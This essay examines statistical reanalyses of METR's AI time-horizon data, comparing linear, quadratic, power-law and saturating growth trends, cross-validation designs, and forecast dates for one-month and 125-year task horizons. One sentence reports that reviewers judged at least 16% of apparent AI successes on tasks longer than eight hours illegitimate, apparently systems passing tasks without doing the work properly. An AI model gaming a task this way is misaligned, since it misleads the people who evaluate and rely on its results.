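The reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaces these two steps with one Bayesian model. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

System j has ability θⱼ. Task i has difficulty bᵢ and discrimination aᵢ, which measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Average difficulty rises linearly with the log of the time people take, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI system as a typical task that takes people 4.7 times as long.

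A system's ability is a trend value for its release date plus a random departure of its own. The four versions of the model differ only in the trend:

- The linear trend has two parameters and gives the horizon a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.
- The quadratic trend has three parameters and lets the doubling time shorten.
- The power law also has three and could speed up or slow down, but the fitted version speeds up.
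- The saturating trend has four parameters and levels off at a ceiling.

The table gives the average forecast date for two milestones, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters associate the second with the automation of coding.

| Trend | Horizon of 1 month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
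| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The saturating trend almost never reaches either horizon. Going from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, or 45 months at 4.3 months per doubling, which matches the linear forecasts. The quadratic trend takes 25 months.

The 6-nat gap is above Stan's 4-nat threshold, so it may be meaningful, but the post gives standard errors only for the totals, not for the differences between them. Adding older AI systems to the data shrinks the gap to about 3 nats.

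The post also describes a fifth trend, in which ability becomes infinite on a finite date. The posterior for that date is almost the same as the prior, which suggests more directly than similar scores do that the data contain almost no information about the date.

### What a single held-out result can test

The post does not describe the folds, but LOO on a model like this normally leaves out one row of data at a time, which here would be one system's results on one task. The fit still includes that system's results on the other tasks, so its estimated ability depends very little on the trend.

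Suppose that trend A predicts an ability of 0 for a new system, that trend B predicts 1, and that systems depart from either trend with a standard deviation of 0.5. The system's results on the other tasks suggest an ability of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.15. Combining these results with each trend's prediction gives an estimate of 0.46 under trend A and 0.54 under trend B. On a held-out task that a system of ability 0.5 has a 50% chance of completing, the predicted chances of success are 49% under trend A and 51% under trend B. A success favours trend B by 0.04 nats, and a failure favours trend A by the same amount.

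The LOO score measures how well a model fills in missing results for AI systems that METR has already tested. We should therefore expect nearly equal scores even if one of the trends forecasts much better than the others.

The same kind of score can be decisive when it measures what we want to know. Korenblit, a data science student who extended the reanalysis, used LOO to choose a distribution for how long different people take to do the same task. Student's t scored −1,097.5, the log-normal −1,164.9 and the Weibull −1,219.3. Each held-out item was one person's completion time, which is what the model is meant to describe, so the 67-nat lead of Student's t is informative. This fits Vehtari's view that LOO suits the part of a model that does not change over time.

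Korenblit also tried two joined straight lines, with a bend in early 2024 and a slope more than seven times as steep afterwards. When stacked with a single straight line, this model received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win". If the stacking weights come from single held-out results, they have the same limitation as the four scores.

### Leaving out a system, or every later system

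Riha and colleagues distinguish between predicting a new observation in a known group and predicting all the observations of an entirely new group. If each AI system is a group, its leave-one-group-out score is

log ∫∫ p(yⱼ | uⱼ, ξ) p(uⱼ | τ) p(ξ, τ | all other systems) duⱼ d(ξ, τ)

Here yⱼ is the full set of results for system j, uⱼ is its departure from the trend, τ contains the trend's coefficients and the spread of the departures, and ξ contains the task parameters. The model's only information about system j is its release date, so it has to predict that system's ability from the trend.

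In the earlier example, suppose the left-out system's results give an ability estimate of 0.8, again with a standard error of 0.15. Trend B then scores about 1.1 nats higher than trend A for that system. This difference is far larger than a single held-out result could produce, but it is small for more than 200 tasks. How much we can learn about the trend depends mainly on the number of systems. Nguyen and Fithian analyse 26 systems, which gives up to 5,928 system-task combinations but only 26 points on a growth curve.

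Numerical integration should be manageable here because each system has only one parameter of its own. Riha and colleagues found that an accurate form of it became infeasible when each group had many. Refitting the model 26 times would also be practical.

To test extrapolation, the analyst has to leave out every system released after some date. Leaving out only one system doesn't test it, because systems released before and after that one remain in the fit. The four trends agree about the past, so they would make similar predictions for a system in the middle of the series.

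| Left out of the fit | What the score tests |
|---|---|
| One system's results on one task | Filling in a missing result |
| One system's results on a family of tasks | Predicting a known system on a different kind of task |
| All results of one system | Predicting a system released among the others |
| All systems released after a date | Predicting future systems |

A 2026 research note from METR uses the second of these designs to compare success curves. A model that gives every system the same slope β predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian improved on that model, as measured by several proper scores under five-fold cross-validation. Neither comparison involves a growth trend, so neither provides a reason to prefer one of the four forecasts.

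The history is too short to test the forecasts at their full length. The newest system in the main reanalysis dates from December 2025, so the quadratic forecast for November 2027 extends 23 months past the data. Holding out the last 23 months would leave only systems released by January 2024. Korenblit's trend bends at roughly that point, so the training data would contain almost none of the faster growth that the four trends extrapolate.

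### A typical task or a random one

METR also reports an 80% horizon, which the reanalysis defines in two ways. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which its chance of success averages 80% over all tasks of that length. The typical horizon resembles a plug-in forecast, while the marginal horizon resembles a full predictive distribution.

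In an extreme case, a system solves every task below some level of difficulty and fails every task above it, so its typical 80% horizon equals its 50% horizon. But with the spread of difficulty in the reanalysis, its marginal 80% horizon is 3.7 times shorter, because more than a fifth of the tasks at any longer length are too hard.

The post argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they describe typical tasks. A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, easy and hard, which brings the result closer to the marginal definition. For one recent system, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for the typical horizon and 5 minutes for the marginal one.

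The post's author then withdrew the claim that METR's method measures the typical horizon, but did not accept that it measures the marginal one. A statistician who works with METR agreed with the marginal definition but got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician thinks the reanalysis probably treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The choice of definition changes the forecasts less than it changes the horizons. For the linear trend, it delays the 80% milestones by 20 months.

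### A sigmoid with a smaller squared error

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) compared growth curves without holding out any data. It fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with three parameters, to the horizons of 15 leading systems. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, a typical miss of about 5 minutes, compared with 340, or about 18 minutes, for METR's exponential.

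The comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways. The sigmoid has one more parameter, and Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. With horizons measured in minutes, a 10% error adds 225 to the total squared error for a system with a horizon of 150 minutes, but only 0.01 for a system with a horizon of one minute. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems, and a single miss of 71 minutes would account for METR's whole error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both the extra parameter and the different fitting criteria.

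Ge and colleagues also built a model that multiplies two curves, one for an AI system's basic abilities and one for the gains from training it to reason step by step. The squared error was 204 with sigmoids for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials. But the exponential version includes METR's curve as a special case, so a least-squares fit would have had an error of at most 340. They instead fitted it to the task results, with priors on the parameters, and calculated squared error afterwards. The errors in their comparison therefore partly reflect how they fitted each curve.

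In-sample error can show that a curve which levels off passes close to the existing points. Ge and colleagues claim little more than that. They say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. The near-equal score of the saturating trend in the reanalysis supports their view that exponential forecasts are fragile.

But their sigmoid also predicts that growth will begin to slow at an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so this one allows only one more doubling after that date. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the next AI system to the same graph and treats the forecast as a leading example of predicting a plateau too soon.

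METR's figures suggest the same. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest horizon in January 2026 was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours soon afterwards. The horizon more than doubled in 2.5 months, from a level already above that of June 2025. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump is uncertain. The result is strong evidence against this sigmoid, but one with a later inflection point would still fit.

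### Errors six months ahead

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes closest to testing forecasts. It compared eight curves using a training set that grew by one system at a time. For METR's horizons, the first training set ended in January 2024. The main measure was the root mean squared error in log horizon for systems released within the next six months.

They applied this test to four measures of capability. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward: METR's horizon, Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed none. WeirdML allows systems only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

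A pair of straight lines, one for systems trained to reason and one for the rest, scored best on the three accelerating measures. The line for reasoning systems starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating scored nearly as well on individual measures. To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time and counted how often a different curve scored best.

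This evidence supports the view that progress sped up in the past, but not necessarily that it is still speeding up. The line for reasoning systems is straight, so extending it implies a constant doubling time. The main data in the reanalysis begin at roughly the same bend, and the linear trend fitted to them already has the faster slope. Epoch's best curve is therefore closer to the linear forecast of September 2028 than to the quadratic forecast of November 2027.

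The test has other limits. It forecasts only six months ahead, about a quarter of the way to the date of the quadratic forecast, and only four or five separate six-month periods fit between January 2024 and April 2026. Each fit uses only earlier data, but Epoch AI chose the eight curves in 2026, when forecasters already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in January 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The test also uses squared error, so it cannot show whether the intervals in the reanalysis are wide enough.

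### Errors shared by every fold

The post's author expects the intervals to be too narrow, because the model treats human completion times as exact. METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Cross-validation cannot detect an error in these times, because every fold uses the same times.

Some of the errors could also change the shape of the curve. The longest times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the most capable systems, according to METR's research note. One rough correction would lower them by about 30%, though the note does not rule out anything from zero to 60%. A bias that grows with capability makes progress appear to accelerate. The latest points also depend on a few tasks. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to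 a little over 7.

Nguyen and Fithian found another possible source of bends in the growth curves. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI systems hardly rises with human time. An AI system whose ability improves steadily would therefore pass through this range quickly and then appear to slow down. The reanalysis assumes a straight line between difficulty and human time, and its author saw little curvature in the data.

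The doubling time is less sensitive to these problems than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

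### The forecasts in December 2026

None of the forecast dates has arrived, and the earliest 95% interval begins in March 2027. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimated doubling time as of October 2026 as 129 days (about 4.2 months), with an interval from 104 to 158 days. That is still close to the reanalysis estimate, but it comes from a straight-line fit, which cannot show whether growth is speeding up.

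New measurements on the old scale have also become rare. METR's original plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and Metavert lists several later systems without a time horizon. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at work that requires judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs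 useful. All four trends were fitted to tasks that a program can mark, so their forecasts may not apply to work that requires judgement.

A rough calculation shows that the trends would be hard to tell apart now. The post's one-month milestone appears to mean a calendar month of about 730 hours, because counting back from September 2028 with a doubling time of 4.3 months then gives a horizon of about 3 hours in November 2025, reasonably near the 5 hours METR measured for Opus 4.5. A working month of 167 hours would give only 0.7 hours.

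On that reading, the linear trend implies a horizon of about 25 hours in December 2026. A quadratic curve that starts from the same 3 hours and passes through the two average forecast dates implies about 50 hours. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so one new measurement could easily be consistent with both curves.

Evidence from outside the horizon data may be more useful for now. Newsroom America reports a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the same is happening at other companies, it favours the accelerating trends.

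The linear trend implies a horizon of about 146 hours by November 2027, compared with 730 for the quadratic. A gap that large would be easier to detect, but only with enough tasks that take people weeks. The longest task in version 1.1 takes less than 30 hours.
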